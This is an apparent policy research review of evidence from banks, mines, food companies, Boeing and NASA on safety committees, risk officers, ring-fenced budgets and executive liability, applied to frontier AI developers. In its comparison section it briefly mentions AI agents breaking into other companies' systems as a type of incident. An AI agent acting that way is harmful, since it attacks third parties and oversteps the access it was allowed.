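Cautious banks may both take fewer risks and hire stronger risk managers, which would make risk managers look more effective than they are. The bias could also run the other way if banks with dangerous businesses hire stronger risk managers because they need them. Ellul and Yerramilli investigated this using Russia's 1998 financial crisis. The banks with the worst losses that year had weaker risk management over the following decade and did not strengthen it more than other banks did. This suggests that a bank's attitude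 to risk persists and shapes its choice of risk managers.

Comparing a bank with itself over time removes the effect of a permanently cautious culture, but not the effect of the bank becoming more cautious. After a scare, a bank might sell its riskiest assets and promote its chief risk officer in the same year, even if the promotion made no difference. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further tests and concluded that such changes could not explain the whole result, but accepted that the two explanations are very hard to separate.

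Four of the six facts in the score are about the chief risk officer and only two are about the board, so the study is better evidence for a senior, well-paid head of safety than for a safety committee. At a frontier AI developer, the equivalent would be a head of safety who is paid about as much as the head of products and can see everything the company is building. Jan Leike's team at OpenAI had far less standing than this, and executives reportedly turned it down when it asked for more compute.

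It may also matter who the risk officer reports to. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) summarises a study of bank shares in 2007 and 2008 by Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid. Banks did better when the chief risk officer reported to the board, but having a risk committee made no difference. Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin found that banks that hired chief risk officers between 1995 and 2010 went on to take more risk with derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on other assets. They attribute this to moral licensing, the tendency of people who have done something responsible to feel freer to take risks afterwards. A developer that has just appointed a respected safety director could react the same way.

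### Risk committees required by law

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 provides the closest test of a rule like the one in the White House accord. It led regulators to require a board risk committee at every listed bank with at least $10 billion of assets. The committee had to be separate from other committees, have an independent chair and meet at least quarterly. All its members had to understand risk management, and at least one had to be an experienced expert in it. Banks with at least $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer who reported to both the chief executive and the committee. These requirements are much more detailed than the accord's.

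Balasubramanyan and colleagues studied 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. Of the 52 that were above the $10 billion threshold throughout, 14 had no risk committee when the law passed and 38 already had one. They compared how risk changed in the two groups, measuring it mainly by how much each bank's share price fluctuated. Risk fell sharply in both groups after the law passed. It fell slightly more at the banks that already had committees, but the difference was not statistically significant.

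They also compared banks just above and just below the $10 billion threshold. A bank with $11 billion of assets is much like one with $9 billion, except that the law required only the larger one to have a risk committee. If the committees reduced risk, banks just above the threshold should have been noticeably less risky, but the researchers found no significant difference.

The results for chief risk officers were worse. Banks that had to appoint one ended up with more risk than the comparison group, by about 23% of the typical sample bank's level. But only four banks had to do so, and the effect was no longer significant when the researchers left out 2008 and 2009, so this is weak evidence that risk officers increase risk.

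A later version with data to 2018 had similar results. The researchers ran 120 tests with several measures of risk, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023) reports that 3% found significantly lower risk, 14% significantly higher risk and 83% no significant effect. Chance could easily produce the 3%. It is less likely to explain the 14%, but the tests reused the same few banks, so that result is much weaker evidence than it would be from independent tests.

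The study's main weakness is that comparing 14 banks with 38 could easily miss a small benefit. The two groups had also behaved differently before the law. Banks that already had committees became riskier during the crisis, so their risk had further to fall afterwards, which could hide an improvement at the other banks. Leaving out the crisis years partly deals with this problem, and the committees still had no significant effect on share-price risk.

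Balasubramanyan and colleagues suggest that some banks may have complied without giving the committee any power, while others may have looked at their risks more closely and decided they could take more. The average number of times the word "risk" appeared in banks' company filings rose from 170 in 2005 to 322 in 2015, but Drexel LeBow's *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* notes that the increase was unrelated to the new requirements.

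These findings are compatible with Ellul and Yerramilli's because the two studies measured different things. Under Ellul and Yerramilli's broad definition, every bank in their sample had a committee that oversaw risk, but the banks differed in how often it met, what its members knew and how senior the risk officer was. The Dodd-Frank study mainly measured whether a bank had a committee.

The accord also calls mainly for a committee to exist, so its results may be similar. A better rule might require a senior head of safety who reports to the board, though neither study shows that forcing a reluctant company to appoint one would work. The company could choose someone agreeable and pay them well.

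### Seats for workers, and women on boards

A safety director would hold a board seat reserved for an interest other than profit. Germany has reserved board seats for workers for decades, and Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining studied the effects in *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021). German law had given workers a third of the seats on most stock corporations' supervisory boards, which appoint and monitor executives. A 1994 reform exempted new corporations with fewer than 500 employees, but most older ones had to keep their worker directors. Jäger and his co-authors compared corporations formed shortly before the cutoff date with those formed shortly after it.

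Worker directors had little or no effect on wages. Companies that kept them invested more in physical assets such as buildings and machinery, and the researchers found no sign that these companies were less profitable. The findings on investment and profit should reassure investors who expect a reserved seat to ruin a company. The wage finding is less encouraging for supporters of safety directors, because higher pay is the most obvious thing worker directors might have wanted. They could argue for it, but a third of the votes was not enough to impose it.

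Worker directors also know the company from the inside, and colleagues can tell them when managers' reports leave something out. A safety director recruited from outside would lack this advantage, but could get some of the same benefit by meeting safety staff regularly without executives present.

*The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions* (Wowak, Ball and colleagues, 2021) examines an outcome closer to safety: recalls by American companies that make medical products such as drugs and devices. Companies with women on the board were quicker than those with all-male boards to recall products with the most dangerous defects. They also recalled more products with minor defects, where managers have more discretion.

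The result suggests that who sits on a board can affect how a company responds to a dangerous product. But these companies chose their directors, and the companies that appointed women may already have been more careful. More minor recalls could also mean that a company made more defective products. The study does not directly test reserved seats, since no law forced the appointments. It also concerns products that customers already have. An AI developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall one it has released for anyone to download.

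### Comparing banks and manufacturers with AI developers

Bank executives, like those at frontier AI developers, can take risks that raise profits in most years and cause enormous losses in a few. Deposit insurance and the hope of a government rescue reduce the cost to shareholders and lenders, much as limited liability does for investors in AI. Both kinds of company are also hard for outsiders to understand.

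But bank risk is much easier to measure than danger from AI. Researchers can use decades of share prices, loan defaults and past crises, and government supervisors inspect the banks. Share prices would be a poor measure of danger from AI because they reflect only what shareholders expect to lose. A safety committee could therefore prevent much expected harm to the public without visibly affecting the measures used in the bank studies.

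Researchers studying manufacturers can count defective products and injured customers. AI developers have some comparable events, such as agents breaking into other companies' systems, but no common way of recording them. A developer with a strong safety committee might also look worse at first because it would find and report more incidents.

Another difference is that no single shareholder can replace the board at most large American banks, whereas Mark Zuckerberg can at Meta. Directors who owe their seats to a founder may be less willing to object than the independent directors in these studies. But if a founder is more cautious than other investors, founder control would protect safety for as long as the founder stayed cautious.

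Direct statistical tests are very difficult because there are so few developers. The Dodd-Frank researchers struggled to draw conclusions from 14 banks, and only six companies signed the White House accord. All six have the same deadline for trying to convene a safety committee, so researchers will have no comparison group of similar signatories without a committee. Researchers could learn more if the companies gave their committees different powers and published how often each committee delayed a release, ordered another test or overruled the chief executive.

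## Statistical studies of financial pressure and personal liability

Workplace injuries are common enough for researchers to test whether companies neglect safety under financial pressure, as all three proposals assume. Most studies suggest they do, although injuries fell at listed companies after private equity firms bought them. There is less evidence on whether personal liability makes executives more careful. The clearest evidence comes from nineteenth-century bankers, while studies of modern American law reach conflicting conclusions.

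### Injuries when money is short

In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016), Cohn and Wardlaw matched US government injury records for 25,380 workplaces with the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them, covering 2002 to 2009. The workplaces averaged about 41 injuries a year per 1,000 employees. Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time where they had several years of records. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation, for example from 20% to 42% of its assets, injuries were 5.6% higher the next year, or about two more per 1,000 employees. Injuries serious enough to keep someone off work were 6.5% higher.

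The debt came before the extra injuries, and injuries did not predict later debt, so the cost of accidents probably did not cause the debt. Bad management could still have caused both, and Cohn and Wardlaw warn against treating this result as strong evidence that debt causes injuries. They therefore studied three events that changed how much cash companies had for reasons unrelated to safety.

| Event | Workplaces affected | Estimated effect on injuries |
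|---|---|---|
| 2004 tax break on foreign profits brought back to the US | Those of companies with foreign profits | 8.7% lower |
| Credit squeeze of 2007 and 2008 | Those of companies with a lot of debt due within a year | 11.9% higher |
| Rising oil prices, 2002 to 2009 | Non-oil workplaces of oil producers | 8.4% lower |

These estimates are for a change in yearly cash flow equal to 14.6% of a company's assets. The tax break and the credit squeeze were much smaller, and each changed injuries by only 2–3%.

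All three comparisons have weaknesses. In the credit squeeze, the affected workplaces were in different industries from the others, and their injury rates had already been moving differently. The oil comparison covered only 19 companies. When Cohn and Wardlaw compared workplaces within the same industry, the effect of the tax break was no longer statistically significant in one of their two models. But the events affected largely unrelated groups of companies and the results were all in the same direction, so it is hard to think of another explanation that fits all of them.

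*Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that workplaces became more dangerous after companies broke the terms of their loans. Such a breach gives lenders the power to push for cost cuts.

Companies under financial pressure seem to neglect safety even though injuries cost them money in lost production, insurance and higher wages for dangerous work. Cohn and Wardlaw put the cost at roughly $99,000 per injury. An AI developer might pay for little of the harm its models do to outsiders, so it could have even less reason to protect its safety spending.

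### Just meeting the forecast

Listed companies also face pressure to meet analysts' profit forecasts. eBay's share price fell 22% when its profit for the last quarter of 2004 missed the forecast by one cent, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, studied companies that met or narrowly beat forecasts, because their managers are more likely to have strained to reach the target.

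About one in 24 workers at companies that met or narrowly beat earnings forecasts suffered an injury, compared with one in 27 at companies that missed or comfortably beat them, according to OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety*. MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017) reports a sample of 868 companies and a difference of 5–15% after adjusting for other factors.

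Injuries were more common where companies had cut discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision, and where employees produced more. The higher output suggests that people were working faster or longer. However, a sudden rush of orders could also tire workers and lift profits just above the forecast without any extra pressure from managers.

The link was weaker in highly unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in workers' compensation, and at companies with many government contracts, which they can lose if their safety record is poor. Workers' compensation is a form of company liability that employers generally owe whether or not they were careless. The weaker link in states where it costs more gives some support to those who would rather make AI companies pay for harm than pursue their executives.

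*Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports that companies followed by more analysts have fewer injuries, especially where internal oversight is weak. Their managers also discuss safety more often on calls with investors. Analysts choose which companies to follow, so these results may reflect a preference for well-run ones. But it is also plausible that pressure to meet analysts' forecasts makes companies less safe, while analysts' questions about accidents make them safer.

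### When business is booming

A developer as rich as Anthropic can pay for safety research, so a shortage of cash is not its main problem. But it loses sales and falls behind rivals if that research delays a model.

Mines face a similar choice when metal prices rise. Suppose a mine earns $100,000 a day and must close for a day to repair a hoist. If higher prices double that, the repair costs it $200,000 in lost earnings. The mine has more money for safety but also a stronger reason to put off the repair.

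*Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) found that the temptation to keep producing usually outweighed the safety benefit of extra cash. The study used short-term changes in world metal prices, over which a single American mine has little control. When prices rose, injuries and safety violations increased substantially. But injuries fell, as Cohn and Wardlaw would predict, when mines received more cash without a stronger reason to produce more.

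Of the injury studies, this one is probably the closest match to growth pressure in AI. Its main limitation is that it covers only one industry, where hurrying is physically dangerous. Someone testing a model in a hurry is more likely to miss a fault than to get hurt, and the fault may not cause visible harm for months.

### Private equity and public ownership

*Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) found that injuries fell after private equity buyouts in the United States from 1997 to 2007. Cohn and Wardlaw's first study suggests that injuries should rise after these buyouts, since private equity firms usually buy companies with a lot of borrowed money. The 2020 study compared each workplace with up to five others of similar size in the same industry, from four years before the buyout to four years after.

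After private equity firms bought listed companies, yearly injuries at those companies fell by 0.74 to 1.00 per 100 employees relative to comparison workplaces, or 11–15% of the rate before the buyout. The improvement began in the second year and lasted at least until the fourth. Surprise government inspections also became 22–29% less likely to find a serious violation, so underreporting alone does not explain the decline in injuries.

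Debt may still have done some harm. Injuries fell less after buyouts that left companies with more debt, though the researchers had debt figures for only some companies. Other changes seem to have more than offset any such harm. In interviews, executives described collecting more information, sometimes including safety data, and monitoring operations more closely at every level of the company.

The improvement was unrelated to whether the new owners replaced the board's chair, added directors or put their own executives on the board. These directors had no special responsibility for safety, so the result doesn't show that a safety director would fail. But it fits the evidence from banks, where having a powerful risk manager seemed to matter more than having a committee.

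Less pressure from short-term investors may also have helped. Injuries fell most at companies that many analysts had followed or whose big investors had traded often, and did not clearly fall after buyouts of companies that were already private. Gilje and Wittry (2022), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, found that American coal mines became more dangerous under the ownership of listed companies, mainly where productivity rose most.

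That is a reason to watch safety at OpenAI and Anthropic closely if they complete their share sales. But neither study proves that stock market investors cause accidents, because private equity firms choose companies they think they can improve, and listed companies may buy the mines with the most room to expand.

### Protecting time as well as money

None of these researchers studied a company with a ring-fenced safety budget. They could not see how much most companies spent on safety, because companies generally don't track it. But their results suggest when such a budget would be most useful and what it would miss.

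A budget set as a percentage of revenue would shrink in a bad year, when Cohn and Wardlaw's findings suggest that safety is most at risk. A fixed sum would not shrink, but it would not keep pace with revenue in a boom, which is when injuries rose in the metal mines. A developer could avoid both problems by reserving either a fixed amount of money and compute or a set share of the total, whichever is larger.

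Even a generous safety budget would not stop executives from rushing. The extra injuries at companies that just met forecasts came partly from employees working faster or longer, which ring-fenced money does little to prevent. A safety team could receive all the compute it was promised and still get only five days for tests that need five weeks. The budget would work better alongside a minimum testing period or a rule that a board safety committee must approve a model's release.

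Executives could also keep the reserved budget intact and cut safety work elsewhere. For example, they might fund the safety researchers in full but reassign the engineers who fix the faults those researchers find. An auditor who checked only the reserved budget would not notice the cut.

### Bankers with more or less to lose

Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, studied what happened at New England banks between 1867 and 1880 when new laws reduced some managers' personal liability.

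Under older American law, a husband controlled most of his wife's property, so his creditors could often take it. New state laws protected the property of women who married after the laws took effect. Suppose two bankers in the same town each had $10,000 and married a woman with $10,000. If their banks collapsed, the one who married before the law could lose $20,000, while the one who married after it could lose only $10,000.

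Banks whose managers had married after such a law borrowed more relative to their own capital, made more risky and fraudulent loans and took longer to admit their losses. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The differences were greatest where the law had reduced a banker's liability most.

The study is good evidence that bankers take fewer risks when their household's wealth is at stake. Bankers who married later were probably younger, and young bankers may take more risks regardless of the law, but youth alone would not explain why the size of the reduction mattered. It is harder to say how large the effect would be on a modern executive with insurance, a company that covers legal costs and a fortune too large for most fines to threaten.

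For many executives, losing their job is a more realistic threat than losing their savings. Kecht and Schneider (2026), in *Bankers' Outside Options and Financial Risk*, studied how bank lending changes when that threat weakens. They estimated bankers' chances of finding another job from hiring at institutions where their former colleagues worked. When these chances improved by one standard deviation, a bank's lending to risky borrowers grew by an extra 1.6 to 3.0 percentage points. The banks did not charge these borrowers noticeably more for the added risk.

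Optimism across the finance industry may lead banks both to hire more people and to make riskier loans. Even so, the result is relevant to AI developers, which compete fiercely for experienced staff. A senior executive dismissed for ignoring safety could probably find another job quickly, so dismissal may be a weak deterrent, while an industry-wide ban would be harder to escape.

British regulators can already impose such bans on senior bankers under the Senior Managers Regime. That scheme is much closer to the proposals for AI than New England's marriage laws are, but its effect is hard to measure because it covers a whole industry, leaving researchers few similar companies outside it for comparison. Surveys are a poor substitute because managers have little to gain from telling their regulator that its rules changed nothing. Penalty counts are also misleading, since they might be low either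 because managers became more careful or because cases are hard to prove. The fine for TSB's former chief information officer shows that the regulator can punish an individual, but not that other managers took more care.

### Nevada's experiment with weaker liability

Nevada's 2001 change to its liability law is a more recent test. The state wanted more companies to incorporate there, and according to minutes from the Nevada Legislature, local lawyers recommended protecting directors from liability. Under the new law, directors and officers owed damages only for a breach of duty that involved intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law.

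Nevada legislators first discussed the change on 22 May, and the governor signed it on 15 June (Zhang, 2017, *Managerial Liability and Corporate Innovation*). Companies elsewhere had little time to move to Nevada in anticipation, so researchers could compare companies already incorporated there with similar ones in other states.

*Litigation Risk and Agency Costs* (Donelson and Yust, 2014) found that the law reduced the value of Nevada companies, especially those whose investors had little other protection. The companies also had to correct more accounting errors. Lenders seem to have become more wary. *Litigation Risk and Debt Contracting* (Chen, Li and Shen, 2020) found that lenders charged Nevada companies higher interest and imposed stricter conditions.

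Eldar (2017), in *Can Lax Corporate Law Increase Shareholder Value?*, disagrees with Donelson and Yust about the law's effect on company value, arguing that they used limited data and misunderstood what the law changed. He looked at the share prices of 106 Nevada companies around the time the law passed and found no sign of a loss. In his view, small companies may benefit from weak liability because it saves them the cost of lawsuits. However, investors may have taken longer than a few weeks to understand the law, in which case his method would miss some of the damage.

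*What Happens in Nevada?* reports that Nevada companies were 30–40% more likely than other companies to publish financial results they later had to correct. The law's effect is hard to isolate because these companies chose to incorporate in Nevada. Most of the difference seems to reflect the kind of company the state attracts, though there is some evidence that the law added to it.

The studies of the 2001 law share another weakness. JD Supra's *Looking For Stiffer Loan Terms?* points out that Nevada companies could already adopt similar protection by amending their charters. The new law made it automatic. If half of them had already done so, the average effect across all Nevada companies would be only half the effect on those that gained protection. A study that found no effect might therefore have missed a real one.

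Weaker liability may also have had a benefit. Zhang and colleagues found that Nevada companies applied for more patents that were later granted after 2001, and that other companies cited their patents more often. The increase was larger in innovative industries and at companies that had faced a higher risk of lawsuits.

This finding suggests that AI executives who fear lawsuits may avoid research that is likely to fail, including much of the most ambitious safety research. The same fear could also make them hesitate before building a more dangerous model, as supporters of liability laws want. A penalty for specific failures, such as skipping a required test, would be less likely to discourage safety research than a general threat of lawsuits.

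Freeing directors from stockholder pressure does not necessarily make them serve the public either. Bennett, Stulz and Wang (2026), in *What Are the Costs of Weakening Shareholder Primacy?*, studied a later Nevada law, Senate Bill 203, which weakened the principle that directors should put stockholders first. The affected companies lost more than 4% of their value and made worse acquisitions. Some of that loss could have benefited workers or customers, but the worse acquisitions suggest that managers used part of their new freedom to benefit themselves.

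In May 2025 Nevada also extended its protection to controlling shareholders, partly in response to a change in Delaware, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *In Nevada, Controlling Shareholders Are Off the Hook*. If another state made AI executives liable through its corporate law, developers could move to Nevada.

### Laws that make suits harder to bring

Other states have adopted universal demand laws, under which stockholders must always ask the board to act before they sue directors or officers on the company's behalf. Agrawal, Adhikari and Sharma (2025), in *Does Litigation Risk Deter Insider Trading?*, found that executives and directors made more profitable trades in their own companies' shares after states adopted these laws. For example, they sold more before disappointing profit announcements. States adopted the laws at different times, so a single boom or crash is unlikely to explain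 the pattern.

However, these laws may not have had the effect that researchers assumed. *The need to validate exogenous shocks* (Donelson, Kettell and colleagues, 2022) found that the laws made no meaningful difference to the number of such suits between 1996 and 2015. It also found no effect on aggressive accounting, executive pay or what companies chose to disclose.

The number of suits could stay the same even if the laws did weaken the threat. If a law halved the chance that misconduct leads to a suit, and executives responded by misbehaving twice as often, stockholders would file as many suits as before. This might reconcile the two studies on insider trading, but not on accounting, where Donelson and colleagues found no change in behaviour. The laws are therefore weak evidence either way about personal liability.

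### From bank losses to AI disasters

Personal liability probably reduces risk-taking when executives could lose a lot and expect to bear the loss themselves. The New England study supports this most directly, and Kecht and Schneider's results also support it. The American lawsuit studies are less convincing, perhaps because insurance and company reimbursement already protected most executives before the laws changed.

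The effect is much less certain to extend to rare and extreme harms. A New England banker could expect to live through at least one depression, and many of his neighbours would remember the last one. An AI executive may consider a catastrophe too unlikely to worry about any punishment for it. Still, the New England banks took their extra risks in the years before the crash, and liability seems to have made other bankers prepare for a danger that was not yet visible, which is encouraging for AI.

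Personal liability also stops growing with the size of the harm once an executive has lost everything. The threat of a later penalty would add no further deterrence against a catastrophe that killed everyone, including the executive.

Who could bring the claim also matters. The Nevada and universal demand laws concerned duties that executives owe to their companies. Stockholders have little reason to sue over a risky release that makes them money, and they might complain about a cautious one. To protect the public, a law would need to let regulators, prosecutors or victims act against executives.

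Workplace injuries are also a limited guide to disasters. Most injuries in the government records were things like sprains, bruises and cuts. A factory can prevent many of them with better training and still have a faulty valve that could cause an explosion. An AI developer could similarly reduce everyday complaints about its chatbot without making its most capable models any easier to control.

The findings about honesty may apply to AI developers better than those about risk. New England bankers with less liability were slower to admit losses, and Donelson and Yust found more accounting errors after Nevada weakened liability. These results suggest that removing personal liability can make company reports less reliable, though critics worry that imposing it also encourages executives to hide problems. The evidence therefore gives stronger support to a penalty for knowingly signing a false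 safety certificate than to one that applies only after a catastrophe.

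## Case reports from aviation, food, mining and spaceflight

According to stockholders, directors of Boeing and the ice cream maker Blue Bell heard almost nothing about product safety before people died. NASA's safety staff relied on funding from the programme they were supposed to check. The chief executive of the coal company Massey Energy received daily reports of safety violations and still pushed to produce more coal.

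### Blue Bell's listeria tests

In early 2015, eight people fell ill with listeria, a bacterial infection, after eating Blue Bell ice cream, and three of them died. The company recalled all its products, shut its plants and laid off more than a third of its workers.

Blue Bell's managers knew of five positive listeria tests in 2013 and ten in 2014. The board's minutes for 2014 don't mention them, according to *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), the Delaware Supreme Court's ruling in a stockholder's lawsuit. The board had no food safety committee, no regular time set aside to discuss food safety and no rule about what managers had to report. Directors did hear good news, such as a report in September 2014 that an outside sanitation audit had gone well. They first discussed listeria on 25 February 2015, two days after the first recall. A month later they passed a resolution supporting the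 chief executive, Paul Kruse, who ran the plants with his cousin.

These facts come from the stockholder's complaint and company records, and the two sides settled for $60 million in 2020 without a trial. A lower court had dismissed the claim against the directors because Blue Bell had cleaning manuals, outside audits and government inspections. The Supreme Court revived it because these measures kept managers informed but not the board.

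Even a weak reporting system can protect directors from such a claim. In 2015 a Delaware judge dismissed one against directors of General Motors, whose customers had died in defective cars, because the company had a system for reporting risks to its board. The committees promised in the White House accord might therefore protect AI developers' directors from lawsuits even if the committees do little to make models safer.

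The recall left Blue Bell short of cash, and an investment fund rescued it in return for a board seat with five of the 15 votes. In February 2016 the fund's director proposed that Kruse should no longer be both chief executive and chair. The board agreed, but reversed the decision in a second vote after Kruse threatened to resign. Only one other director sided with the fund's director. Giving a safety director extra votes could fail in the same way if the rest of the board is afraid of losing the chief executive.

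### Boeing's board before and after the 737 MAX crashes

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, software that relied on a single faulty sensor forced the nose down. In 2013, engineers had proposed a way to detect false readings, but managers rejected it because of the cost and the extra pilot training, according to *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021). The ruling allowed stockholders to pursue a claim against Boeing's directors. Its account relies on allegations that never went to trial.

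Boeing's board had five committees, none of them responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee dealt with risk but focused on matters such as whether Boeing had the money and suppliers to build planes quickly. When the board approved the 737 MAX in August 2011, Boeing was hurrying to compete with a fuel-efficient Airbus model. Three people at the meeting said no director asked how larger engines would affect safety.

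Boeing employees' safety complaints went to an internal group with no link to the board. In the summer of 2018, a senior engineer at the 737 factory warned that he had seen the military shut down operations over lesser safety problems. His manager replied, "The military isn't a profit making organization."

After the first crash, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, took a week to write to the board. He assured directors the plane was safe, but he did not mention the software. When the Wall Street Journal reported that Boeing had not told pilots about the software, he told the board that the article was false.

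A safety director who could speak to engineers directly might have learned more than Muilenburg chose to pass on, but Boeing's board might still not have grounded the planes. After the first crash, the Federal Aviation Administration estimated that, without a software fix, the fleet would average one fatal crash every two to three years. It ordered changes to the flight manual but let the planes keep flying, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. Boeing's directors would have had the same information and a strong financial reason not to ground the planes.

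The directors settled the stockholders' claim for $237.5 million, as JD Supra's *Boeing's Board Agrees to $237.5 Million* reports. Their insurers paid the money to Boeing. The amount was less than the company's average daily revenue in 2018. Boeing also agreed to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety.

Boeing's board set up an Aerospace Safety Committee in August 2019, first chaired by a retired admiral. In January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after take-off. Nobody died. Four bolts that should have held the panel in place were missing, and American accident investigators blamed Boeing for failing to train and supervise its factory workers adequately.

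The committee did not fix Boeing's manufacturing problems, but it may have prevented other accidents. Directors who meet several times a year would not expect to notice four missing bolts, but they could have asked how often workers removed parts without recording it, which was how this mistake went unnoticed. A safety committee at an AI developer would face a similar difficulty because its members can't read every test result. They would need to check whether staff run the required tests and report the results honestly.

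### NASA's attempts to separate safety from the schedule

NASA has no stockholders, but its managers also had to choose between safety and a schedule. In January 2003, foam from the fuel tank struck the wing of the space shuttle *Columbia* during launch. The damage caused the shuttle to break apart on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts.

During the flight, engineers asked for images of the wing, and shuttle managers refused. The engineers then had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the evidence they needed. Safety staff attended the important meetings but said very little, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003).

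The investigators attributed part of this silence to how safety work was funded. The shuttle programme "bought" safety services from NASA's safety offices, so its budget determined how much checking it received and helped pay the people who did it. One safety manager represented the shuttle programme, his space centre and NASA headquarters at the same time, and was supposed to assess his own work independently.

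NASA had received warnings about this arrangement for years. After the *Challenger* disaster in 1986, a presidential commission called for an independent safety office. NASA created one at headquarters, but safety work elsewhere still depended on the programmes for money. In 1990 congressional auditors recommended central funding, but NASA did not adopt it. In 2000 NASA announced safety upgrades to keep the shuttle flying until at least 2012. Managers could reverse this plan, just as OpenAI's managers could reverse its promise of compute, and NASA later cancelled or postponed nearly all the upgrades, partly to save money.

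The *Columbia* investigators wanted NASA to create a technical authority, a group of engineers who would set safety standards, decide on all exceptions to them and check that each shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund the group directly, and it would have no responsibility for costs or schedules.

NASA first gave this authority to selected senior engineers and paid for their work from a central pool. About a year later, it began moving the authority back into its existing engineering departments. The new administrator, Michael Griffin, kept engineers and programme managers in separate chains of command that met only at the top of the agency. *The Role of Governance* (Griffin, 2013) argues that without this separation, either technical perfection or the budget and schedule would always take priority.

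The new system faced a serious test in 2006, when programme managers wanted to launch the shuttle *Discovery* but NASA's chief engineer and head of safety objected because more foam could break off. The dispute went to Griffin, who approved the launch, and the shuttle returned safely. Griffin considers this an example of the system working, because the objection reached the person in charge. The safe return is weak evidence that he was right to approve the launch, since a launch with a 1% chance of disaster would also end safely 99 times out of 100.

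Budget cuts can weaken even a separate safety organisation. In its report for 2025, NASA's outside safety panel said technical authority needs adequate resources and independence from cost and schedule pressure, according to Military Aerospace's *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reports that the panel was worried about recent cuts, which would reduce NASA's staff to its smallest size since 1960. An AI developer could likewise protect its safety research budget from product managers and still lose many safety researchers in company-wide job cuts.

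The *Columbia* case supports a ring-fenced safety budget more strongly than the other three, but money alone would not have got the engineers the images they wanted, because they lacked the authority to demand them. Similarly, safety researchers at an AI developer could have plenty of compute and still be unable to investigate a dangerous model if product managers controlled access to it.

### Massey's chief executive knew

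On 5 April 2010, an explosion killed 29 miners at Massey's Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia. Federal inspectors had found 549 violations there in 2009. Many were for poor ventilation and the build-up of combustible material, both of which contributed to the explosion.

Don Blankenship, Massey's chairman and chief executive, received daily reports of the violations, according to *US v. Donald Blankenship* (Wynn, 2017), the appeal ruling that upheld his conviction. A senior safety official also warned him about the danger. Blankenship told supervisors to concentrate on producing coal and to put off building ventilation systems. Employees told him the mine had too few workers to comply with the rules. Massey still cut staff there less than two months before the explosion, and the cut would have needed his approval.

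The manager in charge of the mine told a grand jury that Blankenship considered it "cheaper to break the safety laws and pay the fines". At the trial, he denied conspiring with Blankenship and said prosecutors had threatened to charge him if he did not testify. But the trial jury also saw Blankenship's own memos.

Massey already had a board committee for safety, environmental and public policy. In 2008 it also promised closer board oversight of safety to settle a stockholder lawsuit that followed an earlier fatal fire. Neither stopped Blankenship from putting production first. A committee that cannot close a mine or dismiss the chief executive has few options against one who knows the dangers and accepts them.

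The case also shows that company penalties can fail when they are too small. Massey treated fines as a business expense, and a large AI developer could do the same with California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation. Higher fines might have changed Blankenship's decisions without the threat of prison.

Alpha Natural Resources, which bought Massey in 2011, agreed to a $209 million settlement with prosecutors over the fatal explosion. It had to spend at least $80 million of this on mine safety improvements and $48 million on a trust for safety research. Prosecutors thus created a kind of ring-fenced safety budget, though only after the explosion.

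### Who paid personally

A jury convicted Blankenship of conspiring to break mine safety laws but acquitted him of more serious charges, including making false statements to regulators about Massey's safety record. He received the maximum sentence for his offence, a year in prison and a $250,000 fine.

Jack DeCoster and his son Peter, who owned and ran the Iowa company Quality Egg, also went to prison after salmonella in its eggs caused about 2,000 confirmed illnesses in 2010. They pleaded guilty under the food law used to convict John Park, the supermarket president, although they said they had not known that the eggs were contaminated.

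| Case | Individuals | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Bell | Paul Kruse, chief executive | $100,000 fine after pleading guilty to a food safety offence in 2023 |
| Boeing | Directors | Insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement |
| Boeing | Dennis Muilenburg, chief executive | $1 million penalty to settle claims that he misled investors |
| *Columbia* | Shuttle managers | Some lost their posts, but nobody faced prosecution |
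| Massey | Don Blankenship, chief executive | One year in prison and a $250,000 fine |
| Quality Egg | Jack and Peter DeCoster | Three months in prison and a $100,000 fine each |

The fines were small for people in these jobs. Muilenburg left Boeing with stock and pension benefits worth about $62 million. Prison was a more serious penalty, but imposing it took a long time. The Upper Big Branch investigation lasted more than five years and produced five convictions, according to the Justice Department's *Blankenship Sentenced to a Year in Federal Prison*. In that time, an AI developer could release many generations of models, and the executives responsible for a dangerous one might have retired.

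Blankenship went to prison under mine safety law, and the DeCosters under food law. Mine operators must follow detailed federal rules on ventilation, coal dust and roof supports, so prosecutors could cite specific violations. AI developers have few comparable rules, so prosecutors would find it harder to show that a reckless release broke the law.

The daily reports that Blankenship received helped convict him, so other executives could respond by asking for fewer reports. Prosecutors did not have to prove what the DeCosters knew, so ignorance did not protect them.

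Blankenship's acquittal on the false statement charges is a warning for supporters of safety certificates, because a vague statement that a company takes safety seriously is hard to prove false.

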